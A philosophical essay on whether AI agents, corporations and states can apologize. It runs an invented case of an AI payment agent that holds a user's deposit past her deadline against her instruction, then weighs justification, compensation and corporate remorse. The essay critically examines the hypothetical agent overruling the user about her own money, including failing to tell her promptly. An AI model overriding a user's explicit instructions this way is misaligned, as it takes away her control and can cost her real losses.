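# Whether AI systems, corporations and states can apologize and make amends

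## What an apology is and what it must contain

In an apology, someone who has wronged another person admits to that person what they did, admits that it was wrong, and accepts responsibility for it. Most philosophical writing on apology concerns one person apologizing to another. But governments, churches, universities and companies apologize too, and they have apologized much more often since the end of the twentieth century. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Apology*, some scholars now speak of an "age of apology". Chatbots also often write that they are sorry when they get something wrong. Whether anyone has apologized in such a case depends on what an apology must contain and what it is supposed to achieve.

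In an invented case, a woman who wants to rent a flat tells an AI agent, a program with access to her bank account, to pay a $900 deposit by 5 pm. The agent holds the payment because the receiving account looks fraudulent, and the deadline passes. The case has three versions, which differ in what was true.

- Version A: the account was fraudulent. She lost only her say in the matter.
- Version B: the account was honest, but the evidence available to the agent justified the hold. She lost the flat and a $150 application fee.
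- Version C: the account was honest, and the agent had misread the account number. She lost the flat and the $150, as in version B.

In version C, almost anyone would think somebody owes her an apology, but it is much harder to say who owes it and whether the agent itself could give it. In versions A and B, the agent had good grounds for what it did, so it is not obvious that there is anything to apologize for.

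### Apologizing as a speech act

The philosopher J. L. Austin called an utterance performative when saying it performs an act. Someone who says "I promise" or "I apologize" in the right circumstances has thereby promised or apologized. A performative is neither true nor false, but Austin distinguished two ways it can go wrong. It misfires when the act is not performed, for example because the speaker is the wrong person to perform it or breaks off halfway. It is an abuse when the act is performed but the speaker lacks the thoughts or intentions that go with it. Lindblom (2020), in *Apology and Sincerity*, similarly divides defective apologies into misapplied or misexecuted ones and insincere ones.

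In version C, if an employee of an unrelated bank apologizes to the woman for the hold, he achieves nothing, because he didn't cause it. If the responsible manager writes a proper apology but sends it to the wrong address, that also fails. But if his letter reaches her, and in it he admits the misreading and takes the blame, she has received an apology, even if he privately thinks she is making a fuss and intends to change nothing. The apology is insincere, and if she finds out, part of her complaint against him will be that he made it.

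John Searle, who developed Austin's work, gave each kind of speech act a sincerity condition, the state of mind a speaker must be in for the act to be sincere: belief for an assertion, intention for a promise, and regret for an apology. Helmreich (2015) explains in *The Apologetic Stance* that, on this view, an apology expresses regret in the way that "Bravo!" expresses admiration, whereas "I am impressed" only reports it. An insincere apology is defective but still an apology. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes the philosopher Richard Joyce as holding that sincerity "is not a necessary component of an apology", though usually a desirable one. Andrew Cohen (2024) likewise separates making an apology from succeeding with it. He says that Boeing itself apologized when its chief executive apologized to families bereaved by crashes of its aircraft, but he doesn't judge whether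 the apology succeeded.

The distinction between an insincere apology and a failed one is hard to apply to a speaker that may have no inner life. Suppose the agent in version C writes "I apologize" and feels nothing. Calling this an insincere apology assumes that the agent is able to apologize, while calling it a failed one means that no apology has taken place and the woman has yet to receive one. Searle's condition cannot settle which description is right, because it applies only once someone has apologized.

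### The elements of a full apology

The Internet Encyclopedia entry reports a growing consensus that an authentic apology has four parts: acknowledging that the incident happened and was inappropriate, recognizing responsibility, expressing regret and remorse, and stating an intention to refrain in future. The philosopher Nick Smith gives the most detailed account. *The categorical apology* (Smith 2005) proposed nine elements and reserved the word "categorical" for an apology that has them all, which it called "a rare and burdensome act". Smith's later summary in *Just Apologies* (2013) has twelve elements. Smith numbers the elements without grouping them, but they fit fairly naturally under headings close to those of the consensus.

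| Group | Smith's element | What it would take in version C |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | Corroborated factual record | Both sides agree on the details: her order, the misread number, the hold, the missed deadline |
| | Identification of each harm | The apologizer names the lost flat, the $150 and the disregard of her instruction separately |
| | Identification of the moral principles | The apologizer says which principle the hold violated, for instance that one checks carefully before overruling someone about her own money |
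| | Shared commitment to those principles | The apologizer endorses the principle and says "I was wrong" |
| | Recognition of the victim as moral interlocutor | The apologizer treats her as someone with a right to answer back |
| | Performance | The words are explicit and reach her, in writing if she reasonably wants that |
| Responsibility and standing | Acceptance of blame | The apologizer accepts fault for the misreading and its results |
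| | Appropriate standing | The party responsible does the apologizing, without a proxy |
| Remorse | Categorical regret | The apologizer thinks the hold a mistake and wishes it undone |
| | Intentions | The apologizer acts for her good and for the sake of the principle, and not merely to keep a customer |
| | Emotions | The apologizer feels sorrow and guilt in a fitting degree, and sympathy for her |
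| Reform and redress | Reform and redress | The apologizer does not repeat the error, makes good what can be made good, and accepts legal sanctions |

Smith insists most on the distinction between accepting blame and expressing sympathy. "I am sorry your daughter died" expresses sympathy, while "I deserve blame for killing your daughter" accepts blame. There is some evidence that recipients notice the difference. Smith reports an experiment in which the legal scholar Jennifer Robbennolt asked respondents whether they would take a settlement offer. Without an apology, 52% were inclined to accept. When the apology expressed only sympathy, 35% were inclined to accept and 40% were unsure. When it accepted responsibility, 73% were inclined to accept. American state laws differ on this distinction. According to Smith's survey of the statutes, California bars the use of expressions of sympathy,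 but not statements of fault, as proof of liability, while Colorado bars the use of both.

Smith finds Robbennolt's idea of a full apology too thin. In her sample wording, the offender says that he is sorry, that the accident was his fault and that he was driving too fast. He says nothing about what he will do next, so he could drive just as fast the following day and the apology would still count as full. Smith's own standard, the categorical apology, is much stricter. It requires the apologizer to refrain from reoffending for life and to show this by resisting temptations as they arise. Nobody can therefore know, when an apology is given, whether it is categorical.

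Two of the elements are hard to apply to the running case. Smith contrasts accepting blame with describing the injury as accidental or unintentional, yet an honest factual record in version C must include the fact that nobody meant her any harm. The natural solution is for the apologizer to state the lack of intent as a fact but not as an excuse, since the fault here is carelessness. The second element is categorical regret, which Smith distinguishes from the attitude of someone who still endorses the decision and is sorry only about its effects. Anyone who stands by the hold in version B, because the evidence did justify it, is therefore defending the decision and cannot apologize categorically for it, however generous the refund.

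### Three ways to read the list

How much a missing element matters depends on whether the listed elements are necessary conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia entry treats them as necessary, and concludes that an interpersonal apology that fails any of Smith's criteria is not a proper apology. On this reading, an agent that cannot feel guilt cannot apologize, and neither can a company, whatever it admits or pays. But this reading also excludes a great many human apologies. A man who breaks his neighbor's window, owns up, pays for the glass and moves his football practice to the park has surely apologized, even if he feels no more than mild embarrassment.

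A looser reading treats the elements as a cluster of typical features. Most games have rules, opponents and a winner, but some lack one or another of these. Similarly, an act might count as an apology if it has enough of the typical features, even if no single one is required. *What Goes On When We Apologize?* (Bennett, 2022) allows some of this flexibility. It lists seven standard elements: words addressed to the wronged party, an admission of responsible wrongdoing, a commitment to refrain, remorse, an offer of restitution, a humble manner, and proportion to the seriousness of the wrong. Bennett says an apology can misfire if it lacks any of them, at least when it could reasonably have included the missing one. Much then depends on what counts as reasonable. The condition excuses a dying man from reforming, and one could argue that it excuses a company from feeling remorse. By Bennett's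 account, Cohen goes further and would define apologies by their characteristic functions instead of by required features, which helps him defend apologies made by groups or by one party on behalf of another.

The cluster reading makes it easier for non-persons to qualify as apologizing, but counting features can give absurd results. If the agent in version C sent the woman an exact record of events, listed each harm, stated the principle at stake, arranged a refund and corrected the fault in its software, but added that nobody was to blame, it would supply at least half of Smith's list without apologizing.

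Smith means the list as a benchmark. He calls the categorical apology a "regulative ideal", warns against all-or-nothing thinking, and says that an apology that falls short of it need not be insincere or deficient for its purpose. The encyclopedia entry treats the elements required for a categorical apology as if they were required for any apology, which does not follow. If the list is a benchmark, the question about the agent becomes which of the twelve elements its message can give the woman, and whether somebody else could provide the rest. It also matters whether she knows what is missing, since Smith warns that victims can suffer a further injury when they read more into an apology than is there.

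This is the most useful of the three readings, but it needs a minimum standard. Someone who says only "I am sorry that this happened to you" has expressed sympathy, not made a weak apology. An apology should at least meet the short definition, in which the speaker admits the deed, admits that it was wrong and accepts responsibility. We can then use Smith's list to judge how complete the apology is, so that one made without sorrow counts as a less complete apology.

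### What an apology does

A list of what an apology must contain does not explain why apologies matter. Bennett uses a case he calls Missing Apology to ask what an apology could add. A speaker describes a friend who once wronged them. The friend is sorry, and the speaker knows it. He has changed, the speaker trusts him again, and the friendship has survived. But he has never apologized, and the matter feels unfinished.

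On some accounts, an apology reassures the victim. The wrong shook her confidence in her own moral standing or in the wrongdoer, and the apology repairs the damage by giving evidence that he has changed. Bennett, who counts Kathleen Gill among the sources of this view, objects that the friend in Missing Apology has already provided all the reassurance anyone could want. Pamela Hieronymi has a related view, on which the damage lies in what the act meant. It revealed that the wrongdoer saw the victim as a person he could treat that way, and the apology renounces that. *An Account of Earned Forgiveness through Apology* (Roadevin 2017) calls this the insult account. We blame people because their wrongs insult us, and we can forgive them once they have retracted the insult, usually through apology or remorse.

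Martin (2010), in *Owning up and lowering down*, argues that an apology often gives the victim a reason to forgive, and that some apologies which fail to do this still give the victim a reason to keep up the relationship or to let the wrongdoer stay in the community. She distinguishes giving someone a reason from merely causing a reaction, as the sight of a war criminal weeping on his knees might move us to pity although we believe he deserves none. This distinction helps us avoid reading too much into experiments. In a study by Johannes Abeler and colleagues (2009), which Smith describes, 45% of people with a grievance withdrew their complaint after a plainly calculated electronic apology, compared with 23% of those offered cash. The apology evidently had an effect, but we cannot tell from these figures whether it gave anyone a good reason to drop the complaint.

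Helmreich approaches the puzzle by elimination. Jack has betrayed a secret of Jill's, and she questions him. Did he tell? Was it wrong? Does he regret it, and because it was wrong? Will he do it again? He gives the right answer every time, and at the end Jill has all the relevant facts and no apology. So apologizing cannot consist in conveying information about oneself. Nor, Helmreich argues, can it consist in expressing regret. If regret is a pang, then a wrongdoer can apologize properly only while he happens to be having one, which fits badly with the fact that apologies should be prompt. If it is a settled view that one did wrong, then to express it is no different from stating it, and Jack has stated it. A promise to reform is not the answer either, because people apologize on their deathbeds and to strangers they will never meet again. (This last objection tells against reform as the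 whole point of apologizing. It leaves Smith free to ask for reform from people who have a future.)

Helmreich's own proposal, developed at greater length in *More than Words* (2013), starts from the idea that a wrong continues after the act. As long as Jack does nothing about having betrayed Jill, he continues to treat her as someone whom it was acceptable to betray. He ends that treatment by apologizing, which means taking a stance towards her. A person takes a stance, for example, by declaring "I'm for Warren", which both expresses support and commits the speaker to further support. The apologizer takes the stance of a debtor who owes more than he can pay. He offers what he has, admits that it is not enough, and leaves the victim to accept or refuse it. She can then hold him to that stance. If he later boasts about what he did, she can say, "I thought you apologized."

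These accounts differ over whether an apology requires feeling. For Helmreich, an apology is sincere if the speaker is disposed to act on the stance and means to keep to it. People are unlikely to manage this without some sorrow, but he does not make sorrow a condition, and he concludes that countries and companies can apologize sincerely. Bennett argues that an apology changes both parties' rights and duties, and that in serious cases it does so only if it expresses the wrongdoer's remorse. He grants that the outward form can be expressive without the feeling, as when a confident speaker acts nervous to keep nervous colleagues company, but he holds that changing the moral situation takes someone who grasps how grave it is. Smith requires emotion for a categorical apology but not for lesser ones. Gill's and Hieronymi's views seem to require a mind that can change, or an evaluation that the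 speaker once held and has given up, and to treat feeling as good evidence of the change. Martin, in a passage Bennett quotes, has the apologizer say that he knows he flouted a legitimate norm and regrets it.

Some of these theories therefore rule out an apology from an AI system without feelings, and others do not. Helmreich's is the most open to one, but it still requires that the system exist later and be bound by what it said, so that the person it apologized to can hold it to its word.

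### Apology and amends

Amends are what a wrongdoer does beyond words to repair a wrong, including paying compensation, though usage varies. Fabre (2023) counts apologies among the amends that wrongdoers owe, alongside reparations, and argues that victims have some duty to accept an apology. Linda Radzik, in *Making Amends* (2009), treats apology as one part of atonement, which also includes moral improvement and reparation and aims at reconciliation. Margaret Urban Walker's notion of moral repair is broader. She describes it as "restoring or creating trust and hope in a shared sense of value and responsibility" (quoted in Bennett), and a community can share this work with the wrongdoer.

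The narrower usage is useful because it shows how one can occur without the other. Suppose that in version C a credit of $150 appears in the woman's account with no message. Helmreich argues that this would be inadequate because she could not tell from the payment alone how she is regarded. Someone who harms her and then pays may regard her as off limits, or as someone they may harm for a price, as kings did when they seized their subjects' property and later reimbursed them. Smith describes a real case in which an employer dismissed a woman days after she announced that she was pregnant. Lawyers thought her case was strong and she could have used the money, but she wanted her employers to admit the wrong and promise not to repeat it, and she never sued.

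Words without amends are weak for a different reason. A company that could easily return $150 but keeps it gives the woman good grounds to doubt whatever it has written to her. Someone who has no means of making amends, such as a dying man with nothing to leave, can still apologize. Words and amends also differ in who can supply them. The company that built the agent, the company that offered it to her or an insurer could refund the fee, and the money would be worth the same to her whoever sent it, but an admission of fault from the insurer would be worth nothing.

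## When overriding a user's interest calls for an apology

An AI system overrides its user when it acts against her wish or interest for the sake of some other value, as the agent did by holding the deposit. What anyone can honestly apologize for depends partly on whether the override was a mistake or the right thing to do.

Social scientists call a statement in which someone answers for unexpected or objectionable conduct an account. They commonly sort accounts into four types: denials, justifications, excuses and apologies. The type depends on whether the speaker admits that he did the deed, that it was wrong, and that he is responsible for it. Someone answering for the hold might deny even the deed ("We never held your payment"). He might justify it, admitting the deed and accepting responsibility but denying that it was wrong ("We held it, and we were right to"). He might excuse it, admitting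 the deed and that it was wrong but disclaiming responsibility ("We should not have held it, but your bank sent us the wrong number"). Or he might apologize, admitting all three ("We should not have held it, and the fault is ours").

In versions A and B, a speaker who believes that the hold was right cannot honestly admit that it was wrong, so anything he writes will be a justification, however kindly he phrases it. But a justification alone seems incomplete, at least in version B, where the woman lost a flat because of the hold.

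One answer is that nothing is missing, because a justified act leaves nothing to apologize for. Another is that she had a claim that the hold left unmet, which calls for an apology or at least an acknowledgment. A middle view is that she may be owed money or an explanation, but not an apology.

### Nothing to apologize for

Bovens (2021), in *Reconciliation*, describes a doctor who chooses the treatment that all the medical evidence favors. The patient dies from an allergic reaction that nobody could have foreseen. The doctor may say he is sorry about the outcome, but Bovens thinks he need not apologize for what he did, because apologies are not due for acts that are "merely wrong in hindsight". Version B is very similar, since only hindsight shows that the hold was a mistake.

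Bovens is less certain about moral dilemmas, which he sorts into three kinds. In a hard choice there are good reasons on both sides but also a right answer, as when professional integrity requires someone to dismiss a colleague who is a friend. In a tragic choice every option is wrong, as when a concentration camp guard forces the mother in *Sophie's Choice* to choose which of her two children to save or lose both. In an authentic choice, morality clearly favors one course but the chooser's deepest commitments favor another, as when Gauguin left his family to paint in Tahiti.

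Bovens doubts both that apologies are due after tragic and authentic choices, where the chooser is culpable, and that they are never due after a hard choice rightly made. If I miss an appointment with you because my child has fallen ill, I have chosen rightly, but I should still let you know and make up for any serious loss to you, and an apology seems natural too. Bernard Williams made this point by saying that moral conflicts are not "soluble without remainder". But perhaps, beyond telling you and making up for the loss, I owe you only regret that I had to choose and that you bore the consequences. Sophie and Gauguin may admit that they crossed a moral line and still say that they would do the same again, and it is hard to see how anyone could accept an apology from someone who says that. Bovens gives the real example of Zinedine Zidane, who apologized to fans and educators for head-butting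 an opponent in the 2006 World Cup final but said he did not regret it.

A justified hold on a payment is a hard choice because there were reasons to pay and reasons to wait, although waiting was right given the evidence. Bovens does not settle whether such cases call for apology or regret, though his example of the doctor suggests regret.

A stricter argument comes from specificationists, who hold that rights have exceptions built into them. Shafer-Landau applies this view to a case in which a hiker breaks into a cabin to survive a storm. If she may do that, the owner's right never covered such emergencies, and so the hiker has not infringed it. Similarly, the woman's right to have her money go where she sends it would always have excluded payments that look fraudulent. Critics reply that nobody has ever listed all the exceptions to even one right, so on this theory we hardly know what rights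 we have. They add that such rights explain nothing, because we must first decide which acts are permissible and then define the right to fit.

These replies have less force when someone has written the exceptions down. If the woman agreed to fraud holds when she signed up for the service, her claim to prompt payment did include an exception. The scope of that exception depends on what she agreed to. Few people who accept holds on suspicious payments would think they had also accepted a hold caused by a misread number, or one that nobody tells them about.

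### A claim left unmet

The opposing view rests on a distinction in Thomson's *Self-Defense and Rights* (1976) between infringing a right and violating it. If you have a right that something be the case and I make it not the case, I infringe your right. I violate it only if I also act wrongly. Suppose a child will die without protein, and the only source is the steak in your locked freezer. You are away and can't be reached. I may break in and take the steak, but I must pay for it and for the damage to the freezer. Thomson asks why I would owe you anything if you had no right that I leave your freezer alone.

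*Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (Feinberg, 1977) describes a backpacker caught in a mountain blizzard. He smashes the window of a cabin boarded up for the winter, and for three days he eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. He is surely justified, but almost everyone would agree that he must compensate the owner. Feinberg says he owes this for the same reason that one must repay a debt. If the backpacker had infringed no right, the owner might deserve sympathy or charity but could not claim compensation. The backpacker's conduct is a justified infringement, meaning that he went against someone's claim for reasons good enough to make the act right overall.

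This argument is about compensation. Feinberg says it would also be fitting for the backpacker to express gratitude and regret, but he does not mention an apology. An argument for an apology needs the further premise that the owner was wronged. Danny Frederick supplies it in *Permissible Right-Infringement, Part 3* (2013), a guest post on the blog Natural Rights Libertarian. He argues that the backpacker owes amends because she wronged the owner, even though she was permitted to do what she did.

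If Frederick is right, the puzzle has a solution, because "wrong" has two senses. An act was wrong if it should not have been done, and it wronged someone if it went against a claim of theirs. Someone who stands by the hold can admit the second but not the first. They can write, "You had a right to have your money sent. We didn't send it, and we answer for that." This is much more than sympathy, but most people would take "we apologize" to admit that the hold should not have happened, so it is clearer to call the message an acknowledgment.

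In *Sorry for Being Right*, Saracino (2024) defends a bolder conclusion without relying on rights in this way. He argues that anyone who harms an innocent person, even justifiably, has a duty to relieve the resulting suffering if they can do so without too great a burden, and that apologizing is a suitable way to do it. If someone diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one, it would be callous to tell the dead man's mother that there is nothing to apologize for because the choice was correct. Thomson, by contrast, doubts that a driver who turned the trolley would have to compensate the dead man's heirs, so the two arguments do not cover the same cases. Saracino extends his argument to Churchill's decision to bomb German cities in 1940, which he assumes for the sake of argument was right.

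Saracino considers the objection that one could express deep sorrow for the mother's loss but decline to apologize, because the choice was right. He answers that someone who offers a justification only insists again that the choice was correct, whereas someone who apologizes recognizes the value of the son's life. But the proposed response already includes sorrow, and the speaker could easily add that recognition without apologizing. Saracino's apology also involves no acceptance of blame and no regret for the choice, and he thinks it is more credible if the speaker says that he would choose the same way again. By the minimum standard that an apologizer must admit the wrong, Saracino has described a full and humane acknowledgment but not an apology, and much of his disagreement with Bovens is about what to call it.

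Basing the duty on relief also creates a problem. Saracino grants that a liar who acts remorseful might relieve suffering just as well. If the purpose is comfort, it is hard to say what is wrong with comforting people with a false statement, and a chatbot can easily produce comforting statements.

### Compensation or explanation without apology

The law has long recognized that someone can owe payment without being at fault. The best-known example is *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.* (1910), decided by the Supreme Court of Minnesota. In November 1905 the steamship Reynolds was unloading at the plaintiffs' dock in Duluth when a storm began. By the time the crew finished, at about ten in the evening, the wind had reached 50 miles an hour and no tug would come out. The crew kept the ship tied to the dock, replacing each line as it wore or broke. The waves threw the ship against the dock all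 night, and a jury put the damage at $500.

The court found that the crew had shown good judgment and prudent seamanship, but still made the shipowner pay for the damage to the dock. He would have owed nothing if the storm had driven the ship into the dock, but those in charge had deliberately kept the ship there, which saved it and damaged the dock. The court compared the case to that of a starving man, who may take food without moral guilt but must pay for it when he can. Two judges dissented because they thought that damage that due care could not have prevented was an accident, and that anyone who contracts to let ships moor at a dock takes the risk of storms.

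The ruling did not require the shipowner to apologize, and it is hard to see what he would have been sorry for, apart from the damage. One could read the cabin case the same way. Frederick attributes to Gerald Gaus the view that the emergency changes the owner's right into a right that the hiker not use the cabin without paying, so if she pays, she has infringed nothing. Frederick objects that this leaves out the experience of having wronged someone and making amends. Many of us would feel that way in the hiker's place, but the feeling may only show that we are used to cases in which people who break windows have done something wrong.

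The hold in version B resembles the *Vincent* case in one respect and differs in another. The agent held the payment deliberately, as the crew held the ship, so her loss was not an accident in the court's sense. But the crew were protecting their employer's property, and the agent was protecting hers. The principle that you must pay for what you use up in saving your own property does not clearly cover a failed attempt to save someone else's. It would apply more directly if the company would have had to refund the money in the event of fraud, because then the hold protected the company too. And the dissent has an obvious counterpart, namely that a customer who signs up to fraud checks takes the risk of false alarms. (Saracino says something similar about job interviews. The winner owes the loser no apology, because by applying the loser accepted that risk.)

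Version B also differs from the cabin case, because the backpacker really would have died outside, whereas no fraudster was waiting for the woman's deposit. Her case is closer to one in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* (Spafford 2025). A glitch makes another woman's computer email a man permission to do something. He does it in good faith, and she suffers a large loss. Spafford thinks the man has wronged her, since she never gave permission, but that he is blameless, and that it would be unfair to make him bear the whole loss when he took all the care he should have. Spafford therefore rejects the general principle that whoever infringes a claim must compensate the claimholder. He notes that Thomson, in later work, and Frederick both accept the principle but make an exception for blameless infringements.

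This is a serious objection to compensation in version B, but the unfairness depends on who would be paying. Spafford's example involves a careful person who has bad luck once. A firm that screens thousands of payments knows in advance that it will hold some honest ones, and it can allow for that in its prices. It seems less unfair to ask such a firm to return $150 than to leave the loss with a customer who did nothing to cause it.

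### What is due in versions A, B and C

| | Nothing to apologize for | A claim left unmet | Compensation or explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A: real fraud, she lost only her say | Nothing | Acknowledgment that the agent overruled her about her own money | An explanation |
| Version B: honest account, good evidence for the hold | Nothing, though sympathy would be decent | Apology or acknowledgment, and usually compensation | An explanation, regret for the result, and probably the $150 |
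| Version C: honest account, misread number | Apology and compensation, since the hold was not justified | The same | The same |

All three views agree about version C. The misreading was careless, so someone can truthfully make all three admissions. The one complication is that a small fault, misreading a number, caused a large harm, the loss of a flat. For such mismatches, Bovens distinguishes amends that convey respect, such as a public admission of wrongdoing, which should fit the fault, from amends that repair harm, such as payment, which should fit the loss. She is therefore due a plain admission of the error, without groveling, and compensation in proportion to her loss.

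Feinberg's view of rights counts against treating Version A as a case for gratitude from her, even though the hold saved her $900. He gives the money in one's bank account as an example of what he calls a discretionary right, which leaves its holder free to do as she pleases, and he thinks it demeaning to treat autonomous adults as if they had no such discretion. In another passage, quoted in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, he says of someone who rashly risks his own life that "he must be the one to decide". A person whose right gives way for good reasons has still lost the use of it, as *On the Rightful Deprivation of Rights* points out about free speech that yields to a clear and present danger.

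On the other hand, the woman's order rested on a fraudster's lie. She wanted to pay a landlord, not a thief, so a brief hold hardly went against her will. But she lost the chance to hear the evidence and make up her own mind. She is owed a prompt explanation and an acknowledgment that the decision was hers to make, but not an apology for the hold itself, or compensation, since she lost no money.

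Version B is the hardest. If we judge the hold by the evidence, it was right, and we can honestly justify it. If we judge it by the facts, it was wrong, but nobody could have known that, so an honest account would be closer to an excuse. Either way, one of the three admissions would be false, so no one owes her an apology for the hold. She is still owed an acknowledgment that she had a claim and did not get what she was entitled to, an explanation of the evidence, and real regret about the flat. There is also a good case for returning the $150, whoever should pay it. That case is weaker if she knowingly accepted the risk of false alarms, and stronger if the hold protected the company as well as her.

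### Apologizing for how it was done

The verdicts on versions A and B assume that the agent carried out the hold decently, but it may not have. It might have flagged the account at noon but told her only at six, an hour after the deadline. It might have told her at noon that "payment could not be processed", so that she spent the afternoon checking her balance. Or it might have explained everything and then suggested that people like her should not handle large sums unsupervised. Needless delay, poor explanation and contempt are wrongs, and the evidence of fraud justifies none of them. She is due an apology for each one that occurred, even if the hold itself was justified.

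Cohen mentions the scene in *Pride and Prejudice* in which Elizabeth demands that Darcy explain why he interfered between her sister Jane and Mr. Bingley. In a later letter to her, Darcy defends separating them on the grounds that he believed Jane did not care for Bingley. But he concedes that it was perhaps beneath him to hide from Bingley that Jane was in London. He thus justifies the override and comes near to apologizing for how he carried it out.

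How an agent overrides someone's interest can matter more than the decision to override it. If the agent had told the woman about the hold at noon, she could have phoned the landlord, confirmed the account number and paid by three. In that case she lost the flat because the agent didn't tell her, not because it held the payment. Failing to tell her was a fault, which makes the question of compensation in version B much easier. A justification can also expire. The backpacker may stay in the cabin until the storm ends, but not for the rest of the winter. Evidence that justifies holding a payment for an hour while the agent asks the customer about it may not justify holding it past a deadline without asking her.

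But apologies for manner can be abused. In version C, "We apologize for any confusion in our communications" would admit a minor fault to avoid admitting the main one. Bovens describes a related maneuver. After Pope Benedict XVI quoted a medieval emperor's attack on Islam in 2006, the Vatican said he regretted that parts of his address "could have sounded offensive". This statement concerns only how others took his words, and does not admit that he was wrong to use them. In a genuine apology for manner, the speaker names something they did and should have done differently, such as waiting six hours to send a message.

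### Apologizing when nobody did wrong

Apologizing anyway may seem harmless, since it takes little effort and the woman in version B has had a bad day. Marks argues in *Apt Apologies* that we should sometimes apologize for blameless acts, such as an innocent remark that happens to hurt someone. Saying only "I am sorry you were put off by my remark" hints that the listener is oversensitive. He suggests that taking responsibility makes us more alert to unintended effects in future.

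That advice is sensible for remarks, because we can usually avoid repeating an offending remark without giving anything up, but it fits justified holds badly. Marks himself says that an apology carries a commitment not to repeat the act, and an agent that sees the same evidence tomorrow ought to hold the payment again. Whoever apologizes for the hold must therefore either make the agent slower to stop fraud, which would be bad for its users, or make the user whose payment was held a promise they intend to break. Saracino is sympathetic to apologies for justified harm, but he agrees that admitting a fault one does not believe in would "only compound the offence".

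A needless apology also deprives the user of information. If she receives the same "We apologize for the hold" in all three versions, she cannot tell whether the agent saved her from a thief, made a reasonable judgment that turned out badly, or misread a number. She needs to know this to decide whether to trust the next hold, whether to ask for her money back, and whether to keep using the agent. In version A, the apology might even persuade her that the account was safe, and she might then pay the fraudster another way.

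An apology can also invite excessive demands. Bovens quotes P. G. Wodehouse's joke that decent people have no use for apologies, while the wrong sort "take a mean advantage of them". He thinks the joke is partly true, since some people use an apology as an opening to demand excessive amends. Cohen also accepts that people who really have been wronged can make misplaced or excessive demands. If a company apologizes for every justified hold, its customers, including some fraudsters, will learn that complaining about holds works.

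These points don't justify a curt explanation. A woman who has lost a flat and receives only a paragraph about risk scores could reasonably conclude that nobody cares what happened to her. A fuller explanation can truthfully include what the evidence was, that the decision was about her own money, that the account proved to be honest, and that her loss matters.

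## Whether corporations can apologize

If the woman in version C hears from anyone about the lost flat, it will probably be a company, whose letter might begin "We misread the account number." It is not obvious who "we" refers to. The person who signs the letter may have learned of the case that morning, and the people who could have prevented the mistake may not know about the letter. If an apology has to come from whoever did the wrong, perhaps no company can give one.

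### The individualist challenge

Cohen and Samp (2013), in *On the Possibility of Corporate Apologies*, respond to an argument for that conclusion. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. A corporation acts only through its members. Whatever it does, some person or persons do.
2. An apology must come from an agent who is responsible for the wrong and feels remorse for it.
3. Only individual people can be responsible and remorseful in this way.
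4. So only the members can apologize, each for his or her own part, and the corporation cannot.

If this is right, most corporate apologies are defective, because the person apologizing is often not one of the wrongdoers. *Why Saying "I'm Sorry" Isn't Good Enough* (Koehn 2013) collects about 120 corporate apologies and estimates that in roughly a quarter of them, the chief executive who apologized was not running the company when the wrong was done.

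Cohen and Samp reply that the conclusion does not follow even if corporations act only through individuals. A football team scores only when one of its players puts the ball in the net, but it is still true that the team scored, because of facts about the players, their roles and the rules of the game. They call their position noneliminative individualism. It is individualist because corporate acts consist of the acts of people who stand in certain relationships, and noneliminative because statements about the corporation can still be true. A company apologizes when someone in the right role does so on its behalf. Cohen says that Boeing's own norms gave its chief executive, David Calhoun, the power to speak for it. In version C, a letter from the company's head of customer service could therefore be the company's apology, but a private note from a sympathetic programmer could not, however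 sincere it was.

In *Who Are "We" to Apologize?*, Wringe (2024) agrees that companies can apologize but questions how far this position differs from a belief in corporate agents. Cohen denies that true statements about a corporation must refer to "some ghostly group entity". Wringe answers that hardly anyone who believes in corporate agents thinks they are ghostly, and that if a company really has acted and owes duties, we may as well accept that it exists. In his reply, Cohen says that corporations can bear rights themselves and thinks the same account could cover duties, which leaves little of the disagreement.

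This explains how a company can speak and be responsible, but not how it can feel remorse, which the challenge also required. In his book *Apologies and Moral Repair* (2020), as Wringe reports, Cohen gives two answers. Companies may have emotions, and even if they don't, an act can be an apology without every feature typical of apologies between individuals. The second answer is plausible because apologies between individuals already vary a great deal. Someone who steps on a stranger's foot can apologize without the anguish we would expect from someone who has betrayed a friend.

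Wringe thinks that accepting corporate apologies without emotion raises two problems. First, it makes sincere corporate apologies harder to distinguish from insincere ones, since among individuals that distinction depends partly on emotion. Second, a corporate apology without emotion may mean less, even if it is a real apology. The second problem seems acceptable, since an apology that lacks one element of Smith's list is only less complete. The first is more serious, because someone who gets a letter of apology from a company has good reason to ask whether the company means it.

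### Companies with views of their own

One way to explain how a company can mean what it says is to treat it as a group agent, with aims and decisions distinct from its members'. *Group Agency* (2011), by Christian List and Philip Pettit, is the best-known recent defense of this idea. LeBar (2019), in *Corporations, Moral Agency, and Reactive Attitudes*, quotes them as calling group agents "autonomous realities". Group agents depend on what individuals do, but we would miss patterns in their behavior if we looked only at the individuals.

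The discursive dilemma, a puzzle about voting, helps show why. Suppose three directors must decide whether their company should apologize to the woman. They agree that it should if and only if it was careless and its carelessness cost her the flat.

| | Was the company careless? | Did that cost her the flat? | Should it apologize? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
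| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent, so the board can't reach a consistent position by adopting the majority view on every question. It might instead vote on the two questions of fact and accept whatever conclusion follows from the answers. The company would then hold that it should apologize, although two of its three directors think it should not.

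Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears*, find the same gap between a company and its members in ordinary business. Their example is Acme, an imaginary manufacturer of industrial chemicals that aims to make a profit and to be environmentally responsible. The directors reason from these aims and decide that Acme should produce steel additives, preferably in a clean way. If clean production turns out to conflict with profit, they may vote to drop the environmental aim, even if every one of them cares about the environment. Acme's positions respond to evidence, fit together reasonably well and determine what its staff do. Björnsson and Hess therefore call them the rational equivalents of a person's beliefs, desires and intentions, which play the same role.

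An individualist could accept the whole story and still object that the directors control Acme, so it is no more an agent than a car is. Björnsson and Hess reply that a person's decisions also depend on events inside her, such as those in her brain, that are not her decisions. We still hold her responsible as long as her own commitments reliably shape what those events produce. Acme's commitments shape what its directors and staff do at work in much the same way.

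### Guilt that nobody feels

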